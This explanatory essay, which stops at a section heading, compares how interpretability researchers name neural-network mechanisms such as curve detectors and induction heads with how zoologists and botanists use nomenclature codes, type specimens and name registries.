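# Shared names and classifications for the mechanisms inside neural networks

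## Features, circuits and the difference between naming and classifying

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network computes its output, by examining the numbers inside the network as well as the text or image it produces. Researchers have found many internal parts that seem to do a recognisable job and have given them names such as curve detector, induction head and name mover. No organisation sets rules for these names or is responsible for catching conflicts, so two groups can give one mechanism different names or use the same name for different mechanisms. Zoologists and botanists had similar trouble naming species. They have worked for well over a century under written codes, which tie each species name to a preserved specimen, and they keep public registries of the names.

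Does neural network interpretability need shared rules and registries of this sort, and what harm could a poor classification do? The harm matters partly because researchers hope to use findings about mechanisms to check whether models are safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns of false confidence when a team reports finding no circuit for deception after examining only part of the network. A team that searches for the wrong kind of object could make the same mistake.

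### The parts that researchers name

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, that depends on the input. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, certain neurons in an early layer produce large activations for a picture of an arc but barely respond to a straight line. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called these neurons curve detectors. Each responds most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original.

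Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. For example, neuron 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share, so an accurate description of the neuron would have to list them all.

This is one reason why researchers now look for features, the properties that a network represents internally, in combinations of neurons. Take two neurons and a direction that weights them 0.6 and 0.8. Activations of 3 and 4 give a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along that direction. Activations of 5 and 0 give only 3, although the first neuron is more active. If the score tracks the presence of a car in the picture, the direction is a candidate car feature, and neither neuron is a car detector. Something similar happens in InceptionV1, where one layer has a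 neuron that responds to wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. An *n*-dimensional space can hold only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

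To find such directions in bulk, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations *h* as *h* ≈ *Dz*. Here *D* is the dictionary, a table whose columns are directions, and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, giving how much of each direction to add. Standard training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared error penalises a poor copy of *h*. The other term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a variant that directly limits how many latents can be active. They trained dictionaries of 50,257 latents for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose internal state at each position is a list of 768 numbers, and let at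 most 32 latents be active at once. Many papers call a latent a feature, but the separate word is useful because a latent belongs to the second network and may not match anything the original model uses.

Transformer language models, which most current chatbots use, also contain attention heads. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head carries information from one token's position to another. Suppose the text runs A B C … A. An induction head is an attention head that, at the second A, brings forward information from B, the token that followed the first A, and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

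The induction head relies on a second head to do this, as *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) sets out step by step. This previous-token head, in an earlier layer, first records at B's position that A came just before. At the second A, the induction head matches A against what is stored at earlier positions, finds the match at B, and copies B to the output. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues drew circuits with features as the nodes and weights as the edges, but in work on transformers the nodes are often whole heads.

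### Identifier, name, label and classification

Papers on these parts use four sorts of expression, often in the same sentence, and it is easy to take one for another.

| | What it does | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Points to one part of one model | Layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 Small | Someone reads it against a different model or dictionary |
| Name | Gives people a word they can use again | "Induction head" | The word already has another use, or the thing already has another word |
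| Label | Describes briefly what a part responds to or does | "Fires on legal text" | The part also responds to something else |
| Classification | Judges which parts belong together | Which heads count as induction heads | Parts in one group turn out to work differently |

An identifier, a name, a label and a classification all appear within a few lines of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which analyzes a circuit for sentences about John and Mary in which the model must supply the name that occurs only once. H8.6 (layer 8, head 6) is an identifier. "S-inhibition head" is the name for what H8.6 is, a head that suppresses the repeated name. One component inside the head has the identifier 101K and a label that begins "fire on pronouns, names". *Weights Read and Write Features* then examines one of the name mover heads, H9.6, and states that the others can be interpreted in the same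 way. That statement is a classification, and it needs its own evidence because it goes beyond anything observed in H9.6.

An identifier specifies exactly which component is meant but does not describe its function. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) found that L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) has the largest induction-matching score of any head in GPT-2 Small. This finding implies nothing about the head with the same identifier in another model. Latent numbers are even less stable, because training a new dictionary on the same model changes the numbering.

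Other researchers have to be able to reuse a shared name. Some names already work this way. For example, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists copying heads, previous-token heads and induction heads as if they were standard parts of a model. But *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people name machine concepts without thinking systematically about whether others can reuse the word.

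Labels carry a different risk because they can be mistaken for explanations. Zhang and colleagues label each latent with the nearest vocabulary token, which might be "Street" or "corner", and stress that this label is a way to refer to the latent and a starting point for inspection. A researcher who claims that information about places can be read from the latent should examine the texts that activate it. Claiming that the model computes with the latent requires a test inside the circuit, such as removing the latent and observing what changes downstream. Claiming that the latent can steer the output requires an intervention that changes the output predictably. Barez and colleagues add that labels such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective choice by the person who wrote them.

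Even the best-known name, "induction head", lacks a consistent criterion. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that copies random sequences literally by prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The paper on episodic memory accordingly requires a high matching score and a positive copying score. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads by attention alone, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends that choice by arguing that copying ability seems to be spread across nearly all heads, so a copying score clearly distinguishes few of them. This argument is reasonable, but a head that attends to the right token without promoting it still passes the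 attention test and fails the one that also requires copying.

### Synonyms, homonyms, lumping and splitting

Taxonomists call two or more names for the same thing synonyms, and mechanisms in neural networks have them too. Some heads carry information about which task a prompt asks for, such as "give the opposite". Most papers call them function vector heads, but Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that another group calls them symbolic induction heads. A reader who searches for one name will miss the work published under the other.

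A homonym is one name for different things. The automatic names of Zhang and colleagues include many. In the first layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, 119,016 closely matched latents share 77,371 token names. The field's basic term, "feature", is also a homonym. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can mean a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element or a node in a circuit.

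Lumping merges groups that others had kept apart. Researchers working on narrow tasks had reported "negative name mover heads" and "anti-induction heads", both of which lower the probability of the expected answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, grouped both as Negative Heads and studied one of them, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the probability of a repeat, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output. The older names described what such heads did on one kind of test sentence, whereas copy suppression describes most of what L10H7 does on any text. Deciding whether the older names are synonyms may therefore require classifying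 the heads first. If every head in the merged group works this way, the names are synonyms and the field can drop them, but if some do not, the names marked a real difference.

Splitting goes the other way. Feucht and colleagues divided induction heads into token-level heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept-level heads, which copy whole words. They took each head's output from a text in which a word such as "waxwing" was about to repeat, inserted it into a text without the earlier occurrence, and measured whether a later piece of the word became more likely. A parallel test used random tokens. Across four models, the heads that scored highest on one test were mostly not those that scored highest on the other. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token-level heads ended the copying of nonsense but left translation working, and disabling the concept-level heads damaged translation and spared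 the nonsense. (The separation was less clear in one of the other models, Pythia-6.9b.)

That is good evidence for two functions but weaker evidence for two kinds of head, because some heads have features of both. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 ranks third among the token copiers but also attends to the ends of words, as concept copiers do, while head 13.23 is a concept copier with some of the attention pattern of a token copier. The 2022 paper on induction heads reported a similar overlap but treated the heads as one kind, stressing that the same heads copied literal sequences and matched more abstract patterns. Researchers have not agreed how small the overlap between two groups of heads must be for them to count as separate kinds.

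Olah and colleagues chose by hand to group curve detectors of every orientation into one family and to exclude neurons that use curves to detect circles or spirals. They gave reasons for this boundary, but another group could draw it elsewhere without making a factual error.

### Universality and the life of a catalogue

*Zoom In* makes three claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, a hypothesis known as universality. The essay calls all three speculative and models them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

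A catalogue depends on universality more than on either of the other claims. An identifier that points into one model is no use once people stop using that model, and the kinds in a catalogue can outlast it only if later models contain the same kinds. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" to observe and catalogue across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope those models stop changing every year. They compared this to a biology in which every species had its own unrelated set of organelles, where people might still study cells, but perhaps only those of a few important species. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

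Olah and colleagues called their 2020 evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image networks of different design, along with high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Similar activations are not enough to establish a match, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise several features closely, find those same features in many models, and then show that the weights between them have the same structure. A catalogue would need this demanding test, since correlation alone could lead it to list the fur and dog-body detectors as the same feature.

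In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still expected universality to hold to some extent, and described each universal feature as a foothold in future models. His examples came mostly from vision, because superposition had made comparable structure hard to find in language models. By 2026, Barez and colleagues distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Recurring attention patterns and circuits support weak universality, the claim that models converge on the same algorithms even if they encode them differently. Strong universality, the claim that the internal representations themselves converge, has less support, and recent work has found that the similarity measures used as evidence for it are fragile.

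If only the weak version is true, a catalogue's entry for the induction circuit could apply across models, provided it described the steps: mark each position with the token before it, find an earlier position whose mark matches the current token, and copy the token at that position as the prediction. The catalogue would need a new list for every model of the heads that carry out those steps and the directions they read and write.

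## How the zoological and botanical codes settle disputes over names

A name for a mechanism can outlast the model in which researchers found it only if its meaning stays stable while opinions change about what belongs under it. Biologists had this problem with species and dealt with it by separating classification from naming. Taxonomists decide which organisms form a group, and nobody regulates that decision. A written code then determines which name the group must have, given the boundaries they chose.

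The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN), a body of zoologists, writes the code for animal names and rules on disputes. According to the ICZN's *Introduction* to the current edition, the rules grew out of the confusion of the early nineteenth century, when naturalists working independently gave the same animals different names. Hugh Strickland drafted the most important early set in 1842, for a committee that included Charles Darwin. A congress of zoologists appointed the Commission in 1895, and the first international code followed in 1905. The Commission adopted the current fourth edition by 24 votes to 2, according to the ICZN's *Preface to the Fourth Edition*.

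Botanists have a separate code, which also covers algae and fungi. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy's *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants* traces its rules to a set that Alphonse de Candolle published in 1867. A congress amends the rules about every six years, and the association's journal publishes most proposals to change them. The current version, the Madrid Code, appeared in July 2025.

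The zoological code has no legal force. Zoologists follow it voluntarily, and the Commission does not look for breaches, as the ICZN's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain.

### How a name becomes the valid one

A zoologist who proposes a name must first make it "available", meaning that other zoologists have to take it into account. The name must date from no earlier than 1758, the year of the tenth edition of Linnaeus's *Systema Naturae*. It must use the Latin alphabet, and a species name must appear with a genus name. For names published after 1930, the author must also give a description meant to distinguish the animal from others, or refer to an earlier one. Since 2000, the author has also had to state that the name is new, fix a type specimen for it and, if that specimen is preserved, say which collection will hold it.

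A name that fails these tests has no standing, however widely people know it. Peter Scott and Robert Rines published *Nessiteras rhombopteryx* in *Nature* as a name for the Loch Ness Monster, but it is unavailable because the zoological code excludes hypothetical animals. A name does not have to be accurate, though. *Apus*, the genus of the swifts, comes from the Greek for "without feet", and the name stands even though swifts have feet.

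When several available names apply to one group, the valid name is normally the oldest, under the ICZN's *Article 23. Principle of Priority*. For example, zoologists now think that two parasitic wasps, *Trichopria aequata* (1858) and *Trichopria isis* (1980), are a single species, so its name is *T. aequata*. Priority applies even if the earlier author saw only part of the animal, or if two authors named the male and the female as separate species. The quality of the older description makes no difference, and authors cannot withdraw a name they coined on the grounds that it is inappropriate.

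The younger name becomes a junior synonym. It is still available, and a zoologist who thinks the two groups are distinct may go on using it.

Homonyms need a different rule. Linnaeus called a crab *Cancer strigosus* in 1761, and Herbst gave the same name to a different crab in 1799. The ICZN's *Article 52. Principle of Homonymy* allows only the older use to stand, so Herbst's crab needs another name. Genus names can clash too. *Article 53. Definitions of homonymy* gives the example of *Noctua*, which Linnaeus used for moths in 1758 and Gmelin used for birds in 1771. Reclassification can also create homonyms. Two species in different genera may share the second word of their names without conflict until somebody moves one into the other's genus.

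The rule applies only within each code, so *Ficus* is a valid genus of sea snails and also the genus of figs. The overlap is allowed on the assumption that few readers will confuse the two.

The two codes use the word "valid" differently. A zoologist's "available" name is roughly a botanist's "validly published" name, while a zoologist's "valid" name is close to a botanist's "correct" name. The International Union of Biological Sciences supported work on a single code for all organisms, but the ICZN, which it oversees, concluded that the codes had diverged so far that imposing common rules on existing names would itself cause instability. This favours agreeing on rules early, though it shows only that separate systems are hard to join later, and fields that start with a single system may have other problems.

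### Type specimens

Typification connects a name to an animal, whereas priority and homonymy compare names with other names. Under the ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification*, each species name has a name-bearing type, usually one specimen in a museum. A genus has a type species and a family has a type genus, so a family name is also connected to a specimen through a genus and a species.

| Kind of type | What it is |
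|---|---|
| Holotype | The single specimen fixed as the type when the author first describes the species |
| Syntypes | Several specimens that bear the name jointly, because the author fixed no single one |
| Lectotype | One of the syntypes, which a later author selects to bear the name alone |
| Neotype | A replacement that a later author designates when no name-bearing specimen seems to survive |

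Lectotypes are useful because a set of syntypes may turn out to contain more than one species, leaving it unclear which one the name belongs to. Once an author has validly chosen a lectotype, later choices have no effect. For example, Richard Owen described the extinct marsupial lion *Thylacoleo carnifex* in 1858 with a picture of a skull, and zoologists took the skull to be the only specimen until it emerged that Owen had also used a piece of jaw from another place. Under the ICZN's *Article 74. Name-bearing types fixed subsequently from the type series*, an 1876 remark by Frederick McCoy, who called the skull the type, counts as the choice of a lectotype.

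A neotype requires more justification. The ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes* permits one only when there is an exceptional need, such as real doubt about which species a name refers to. The author must explain why the original seems lost and how they tried to trace it. The replacement should agree with what is known of the original, come from as near as practicable to the same place, and belong to an institution that will preserve it and let researchers study it. If the lost specimen turns up, it becomes the type again unless the Commission rules otherwise.

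Botanists use most of the same terms, with some differences. IAPT's *Article 9*, from the 2018 edition that the Madrid Code replaced, allows an illustration to serve as a type in some cases. It also provides for an epitype, a specimen that helps to interpret a type too ambiguous to identify. Linnaeus's specimen of the glasswort *Salicornia europaea* lacks the characters needed to place it within a group whose members botanists distinguish best by molecular evidence. In 2012 Kadereit and colleagues therefore designated a molecularly tested plant from the type locality in Sweden as the epitype. This settled which plants the name covers, while Linnaeus's specimen remained the type.

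A type need not be typical of its species in either code. IAPT's *Article 7*, also from the 2018 edition, describes it as "not necessarily the most typical or representative element". A zoological type can be of either sex and any life stage, and it can be part of an animal. Types don't have to be typical because their purpose is to fix what a name refers to. An author who names a species may have a single specimen and no idea how much the species varies. If the type had to be average, each new collection could shift the average and give a reason to replace the type, so what a name refers to would change whenever knowledge improved. Descriptions, measurements and further specimens show what the species is like.

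The specimen has to survive, and others have to be able to examine it. The ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions* calls types "international standards of reference" and recommends that museums label them clearly, keep them safe and publish lists of those they hold.

### Merging two groups and splitting them again

Suppose that in 1850 a zoologist names species A from specimen *a*, and in 1900 another zoologist names species B from specimen *b*. A third later decides that the two species differ only by ordinary variation and merges them. The merged species contains two types, each with a name attached. It takes the older name, A, and B becomes a junior synonym. Specimen *b* remains the type of the name B.

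Later still, someone concludes from genetic evidence that there were two species after all, and looks for the types. The group that contains *a* takes the name A, and the group that contains *b* takes the name B. If the new boundary runs somewhere else, the same procedure can give a different result.

| How the zoologist draws the boundaries | Where the types fall | Valid names |
|---|---|---|
| Two species, as at first | *a* in one, *b* in the other | A and B |
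| One species | *a* and *b* together | A |
| Two species again, on the old boundary | *a* in one, *b* in the other | A and B |
| Two species, on a new boundary | *a* and *b* together in one, neither in the other | A, and a new name for the group that contains no type |

In all four cases, the zoologist decides which animals belong in a group, and the code then determines the group's name. Under the code, names with the same type are objective synonyms, and they remain synonyms whatever is discovered about the animals. Names with different types are subjective synonyms, but only for people who put both types in one group. Whether "negative name mover head" and "anti-induction head" are synonyms is subjective in the same sense.

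The dinosaur genera *Apatosaurus* and *Brontosaurus* went through this sequence. The American palaeontologist Othniel Charles Marsh named *Apatosaurus ajax* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus excelsus* in 1879, from different skeletons. In 1903 Elmer Riggs argued that the *Apatosaurus* skeleton came from a young animal and that both species belonged in one genus. *Apatosaurus* was the older name, so it became the name of the combined genus. Riggs kept the two species separate, so *Brontosaurus excelsus* became *Apatosaurus excelsus*.

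*A Specimen-Level Phylogenetic Analysis and Taxonomic Revision of Diplodocidae* (Tschopp, Mateus and Benson, 2015) reopened the question. Tschopp and his colleagues scored individual skeletons, as well as whole species, for 477 anatomical characters and built a family tree from the scores. To separate genera, they counted the differences between neighbouring branches and applied a numerical threshold. By that standard, *Apatosaurus* and *Brontosaurus* were separate genera. The name *Brontosaurus* had stayed with its type species, *excelsus*, through more than a century of disuse, and it came back into use without a petition or vote.

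Some palaeontologists did not accept the split. They can still write *Apatosaurus excelsus*, since the zoological code allows both that name and *Brontosaurus excelsus*. The two sides disagree about how different two genera should be, and the code sets no threshold for that.

### Exceptions that protect established names

Under strict priority, someone who finds a forgotten name in an old book, a few years older than the name everybody uses, could force a change that helps nobody. The zoological code therefore requires zoologists to keep the younger name if two conditions hold. The first is that nobody has used the older name as valid since 1899. The second is that the younger name has appeared as the presumed valid name in at least 25 works by at least 10 authors during the previous 50 years, over a span of at least 10 years. An author who finds that both conditions hold publishes the evidence,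 and the younger name then takes precedence.

However famous *Brontosaurus* became, it could not have displaced *Apatosaurus* by this route, because palaeontologists used *Apatosaurus* after 1899. Anyone who wanted to call the merged genus *Brontosaurus* would have had to apply to the Commission.

Since 1913, the Commission has had the power to suspend the rules in particular cases, under a resolution cited in the ICZN's *Article 78. Powers and duties of the Commission*. It may do so when it judges that applying a rule would disturb stability or universality or cause confusion. The ICZN's *Explanatory Note* adds that no individual may do this alone. A ruling in one case sets no precedent for others.

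Some rulings leave the classification open. The butterfly genus name *Argyreus* (1777) is older than *Argynnis* (1807), so merging the two genera would normally have made *Argynnis* the synonym. In 1945 the Commission gave *Argynnis* precedence. The ICZN's *Article 81. Use of the Plenary Power* explains that *Argyreus* remains available to anyone who considers it a distinct genus or a subgenus within *Argynnis*.

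The Commission can also replace a type. The only existing type specimen of the bug *Aradus caucasicus*, named in 1857, turned out to belong to a different species from the one zoologists called by that name. Applying the name to the specimen's species would have disrupted the names of both species. Kerzhner and Heiss asked in 1993 for a replacement type (a neotype) that fitted the accepted usage, and the Commission agreed the next year.

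Botanists achieve similar results by conserving or rejecting names, and they make these exceptions routinely. Specialist committees examine each proposal, a General Committee makes a recommendation, and the congress's Nomenclature Section decides whether to ratify it. *The Madrid Nomenclature Section* (Klopper, Muasya and Smith, 2025) reports that the 2024 meeting accepted recommendations to conserve 253 names, reject 79, and not conserve 84 others. Some of the successful proposals conserved a name with a particular type, as with the Aleppo pine, *Pinus halepensis*.

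### Two disputes: *Drosophila* and *Acacia*

Disputes have arisen under both codes when a large, well-known genus seemed to need dividing and its type was in an inconvenient part of it.

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is among the most studied animals in biology. Its genus has more than 1,400 species, and evolutionary trees show that several other genera branch from within it. One remedy is to split *Drosophila*, but the old name stays with the type species, *Drosophila funebris*, which is on a different branch from *melanogaster*. If the genus splits between those branches, the laboratory fly becomes *Sophophora melanogaster*.

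Kim van der Linde, Gerhard Bächli and colleagues (2007) petitioned the Commission to prevent this by making *melanogaster* the type species (Case 3407, *Drosophila Fallén, 1823*). They argued that an enormous literature in genetics and medicine uses the existing name, and that changing it would confuse many people who are not taxonomists. Opponents replied that the relationships within the genus were still unsettled and that nobody was obliged to divide it. They also pointed out that if the type were moved and the genus then split, the many species close to *funebris* would lose the name *Drosophila* instead.

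In 2010 the Commission rejected the petition by 23 votes to 4, and *funebris* remains the type species. The ruling did not rename the laboratory fly. Zoologists who keep the broad genus still call it *Drosophila melanogaster*, as do most biologists.

The decision on *Acacia* went the other way. Botanists long understood this genus of trees and shrubs to include well over 1,000 species across Australia, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Evidence then accumulated that the genus was several separate lineages. Its type was a species from Africa and Asia that belongs to a lineage of roughly 160 species. Another lineage, almost entirely Australian, has about 1,000. Under the ordinary rules, the smaller group would have kept the name *Acacia*, and the Australian wattles would have become *Racosperma*.

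Two Australian botanists, Anthony Orchard and Bruce Maslin, proposed in 2003 to conserve the name *Acacia* with an Australian species as its type. They argued mainly that this would require new names for far fewer species than keeping the existing type would. Luckow and colleagues (2005), in *Acacia: The Case Against Moving the Type to Australia*, objected that the number of species was a poor measure of disruption. The African, Asian and American trees grow in many more countries, and people there also depend on the name in farming, forestry and everyday speech. Opponents also objected to setting aside an established type to benefit one region.

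The specialist committee supported the proposal by 9 votes to 6, and the General Committee endorsed it. At the 2005 congress in Vienna, 54.9% of the votes went against the recommendation. The chair had ruled that overturning it required 60%, so the recommendation stood with 45.1% support. Critics called this minority rule and argued that the change should have needed 60%. They raised the matter again at the 2011 congress in Melbourne, which upheld the Australian type by roughly two to one. Most of the African species are now in *Vachellia* or *Senegalia*.

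Botanists moved a type to protect a familiar name and zoologists refused to, but the two decisions are easier to reconcile if the aim is to rename as few species as possible. Moving the type of *Acacia* saved a large group of species from being renamed, while moving the type of *Drosophila* would have put a large group at risk of it. The case for keeping *melanogaster* in *Drosophila* would have been much stronger if judged by the number of papers using the name. Neither code gives a formula for weighing species against papers, or either of them against use of a name outside science, so voters have to use a good deal of judgement in deciding what "stability" requires.

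### A commission's ruling and a congress's vote

The Commission has fewer than thirty members. People interested in a case can send written comments before the members vote, and the Commission publishes its decision as an Opinion. This process suits technical questions, and petitioners can bring a case without waiting for a congress. It also lets a small group make a decision that affects thousands of geneticists.

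A botanical congress is more open but has its own distortions. In Madrid, 173 people from 36 countries attended the Nomenclature Section, and they also carried the votes of 192 institutions. Anyone could watch online, but only those in the room could speak or vote. Two of the South Africans present held 16 proxy votes between them for nine herbaria (collections of preserved plants). Larger and more active institutions could have more votes than others until the Madrid meeting, in 2024, gave each institution one vote to reduce the geographic imbalance.

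It also changed the threshold at issue in the *Acacia* dispute. Klopper and colleagues report that a simple majority can now accept a General Committee recommendation. Under that rule, 45.1% of the vote would not have been enough in Vienna.

A congress can also change a rule for a whole class of names, whereas an Opinion of the Commission applies only to the case before the Commission. Botanists at the congress in Madrid voted to change every species name containing a root that is a racial slur in southern Africa, so that the names now read as if they meant "from Africa". The proposal passed with 63% of the vote, and amendments require 60%. The decision changed long-standing spellings for an ethical reason, which suggests that stability is one of several aims when the people who use the names can vote.

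Neither procedure is clearly better on this evidence. The *Acacia* dispute lasted eight years from proposal to final vote and left many botanists dissatisfied, but it was harder to settle fairly because people on different continents wanted opposite outcomes. The *Drosophila* case took about three years, and the Commission had the easier option of leaving things as they were.

### What a type specimen fixes

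Lorraine Daston (2004), in *Type Specimens and Scientific Memory*, traces how botanists came to accept a single specimen, even an odd one, as the bearer of a name. Earlier naturalists had wanted a type to represent the essential form of a species. Daston treats types as part of a discipline's memory, because later botanists can still examine the plant in the herbarium after the author has died and the description has become hard to interpret.

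Philosophers noticed that the use of type specimens resembles a theory of names associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, a name gets its reference from an original act of naming, and later users refer to the same thing even if their beliefs about it are wrong. If an author describes a species as "the striped beetle with six spots" and the beetle has seven, the description fails to pick it out, but the type specimen keeps the name attached to the species.

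Alex Levine raised a puzzle about type specimens in 2001. The person who names a species could easily have picked another specimen, so it seems a matter of chance that this one is the type. Yet if the name means "the species that this specimen belongs to", the type apparently must belong to the species it names. Matthew Haber (2012), in *How to Misidentify a Type Specimen*, argued that a type can fail to belong to that species. Taxonomists do find that a type belongs to a different species from the one everybody had in mind, and the codes let them correct this. Joeri Witteveen (2015), in *Naming and Contingency*, answered that this argument confuses two questions. In his view, which specimen becomes the type is a matter of chance, but as long as it is the type, the name applies to whatever species contains it.

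Zoologists knew which species of bug they meant by *Aradus caucasicus* and treated the specimen as the mistake, which supports Haber. Witteveen can reply that they needed a ruling because the name was legally tied to the specimen, and that the Commission gave the name a new type. The wording of the zoological code fits Witteveen better, since it bases a group's valid name on the types inside the group's boundaries and makes no exception for surprising types. But Haber is right that accepted usage can override a specimen, if someone applies to the Commission and the Commission agrees.

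The dispute matters beyond philosophy because a field has to choose what to base its names on. "Induction head" has no type. A type would give people a fixed example to return to when definitions conflict, but people would still have to decide how similar another head must be to deserve the same name.

### What the codes leave open

That last question belongs to taxonomy, which the codes are designed not to regulate. The ICZN describes changing group boundaries as a sign that taxonomy is healthy, and does not expect biologists to agree on final definitions of their groups soon. If interpretability researchers had adopted rules like the zoological ones before Feucht and colleagues divided induction heads into two groups, the rules could have determined which group kept the old name, but not whether the division was correct.

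The codes' rules and rulings also provide only limited evidence about the benefits of having a code. Biologists have never run a controlled comparison of zoology with and without one. The rulings are a biased sample, because the Commission considers mainly the cases that someone brings to it, and most names never cause a dispute. *Brontosaurus* shows that a name can return to use after a century with its reference intact, but not that the code helped palaeontologists learn anything about sauropods sooner. Evidence for that would have to come from research practice, for instance from how often researchers miss relevant papers or combine data on the wrong species when names are in disorder.

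## Curated registries and who may decide a classification

Priority can settle which name a group should have only if people can find the names others have already published. Several sciences keep registries for this purpose. Some registries only record names, while others also decide what the names apply to.

| Registry | What a record holds | Who adds or changes it | Compulsory? | Faulty or retired entries |
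|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooBank (animals) | Publications, names, authors, type specimens | Anyone with an account, usually an author or publisher | Only for electronic publications | The 2012 rules set no procedure for withdrawal |
| Fungal repositories | Name, place of publication, location of the type | Authors submit, curators process | Yes, for every new name | The record stays, with a note that the name is invalid |
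| SeqCode Registry (bacteria and archaea) | Name, type genome, quality figures, link to the paper | Authors submit, curators approve | Yes, for names under the SeqCode | Curators screen entries before approval and can correct spelling later |
| HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (human genes) | Approved symbol and name, older symbols, aliases, location | Committee staff, often at a researcher's request | No, but many journals ask for approved symbols | The record stays, marked as withdrawn |
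| Gene Ontology (what genes do) | Terms with definitions, and annotations that link genes to terms | Editors change terms, curators add annotations | No | The term stays, marked as obsolete |
| International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses | Name, place in the classification, history | Anyone may propose, the committee votes | Yes, for official recognition | The group leaves the current list but stays in the history |

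### Compulsory registration of animal and fungal names

ZooBank, the ICZN's online register, opened in 2006. In 2012 the Commission began to recognise works that exist only in electronic form and made registration compulsory for them. Under the *Amendment of Articles 8, 9, 10, 21 and 78* (2012), an electronic work counts as published only if it is registered in ZooBank first and contains evidence of this, such as the registration number. The ZooBank record must also name an archive, separate from the publisher, that intends to keep the work permanently. Printed works need no registration.

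The rule applies to the work, not to each name in it. The Commission first proposed requiring authors to register new names but not other decisions that affect names, such as the choice of a lectotype. If an author forgot to register them, the paper's new names would have had no standing, while its other decisions would have taken effect. Requiring registration of every decision was also impractical, because authors can make some decisions without saying so. The Commission therefore left the registration of individual names and decisions voluntary.

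A small error in the registration number, such as a missing last digit, does not stop a work from counting as published, provided that readers can match it to a record made beforehand. But if the author meant to register the work and forgot, its new names are unavailable. This happened to *Hemicaloosia graminis*, a nematode worm that Zeng and colleagues described in 2012, as Inserra, Stanley and colleagues (2013) explained in *Disregarding ZooBank registration results in the unavailability of Hemicaloosia graminis*. A compulsory registry therefore adds a way for a name to fail that is unrelated to the quality of the research.

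Since 2013, mycologists have recognized a new fungal name only if its author registered it with MycoBank, Index Fungorum or Fungal Names before publication and cited the identifier it was given. In 2019 they extended the rule to types chosen after a name was published, according to *From the Shenzhen Code to the Madrid Code*. Botanists don't have to register new plant names. For vascular plants, the staff of an index find new names in journals and books and record them after publication.

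A fungal record must include the place of publication and the holder of the type, which *Fungal biological resources to support international development* describes as a dried specimen or a culture preserved in an inactive state. If the record and the publication disagree, the publication is definitive. The 2011 congress adopted the rule, and its *Report on botanical nomenclature* records this provision as an amendment from the floor.

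Authors were already registering about 80% of new fungal names voluntarily when the congress met, as the mycologist David Hawksworth told the delegates. An international meeting of mycologists had also unanimously supported the proposal to require registration. The rule therefore required all authors to do what most already did, which makes it hard to tell how much of the apparent success of fungal registration is due to the rule. Comparisons between fields with and without registries have the same problem, because the researchers who set up a registry may be those who would have kept good records anyway.

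Compulsory registration also left open who should do the work. In 2016, when plant, fungal and animal registries were working on a shared system, *A common registration-to-publication automated pipeline for nomenclatural acts for higher plants* still listed as open questions whether authors, curators or publishers should register a name, and who should check the publication details.

### A genome sequence as the type

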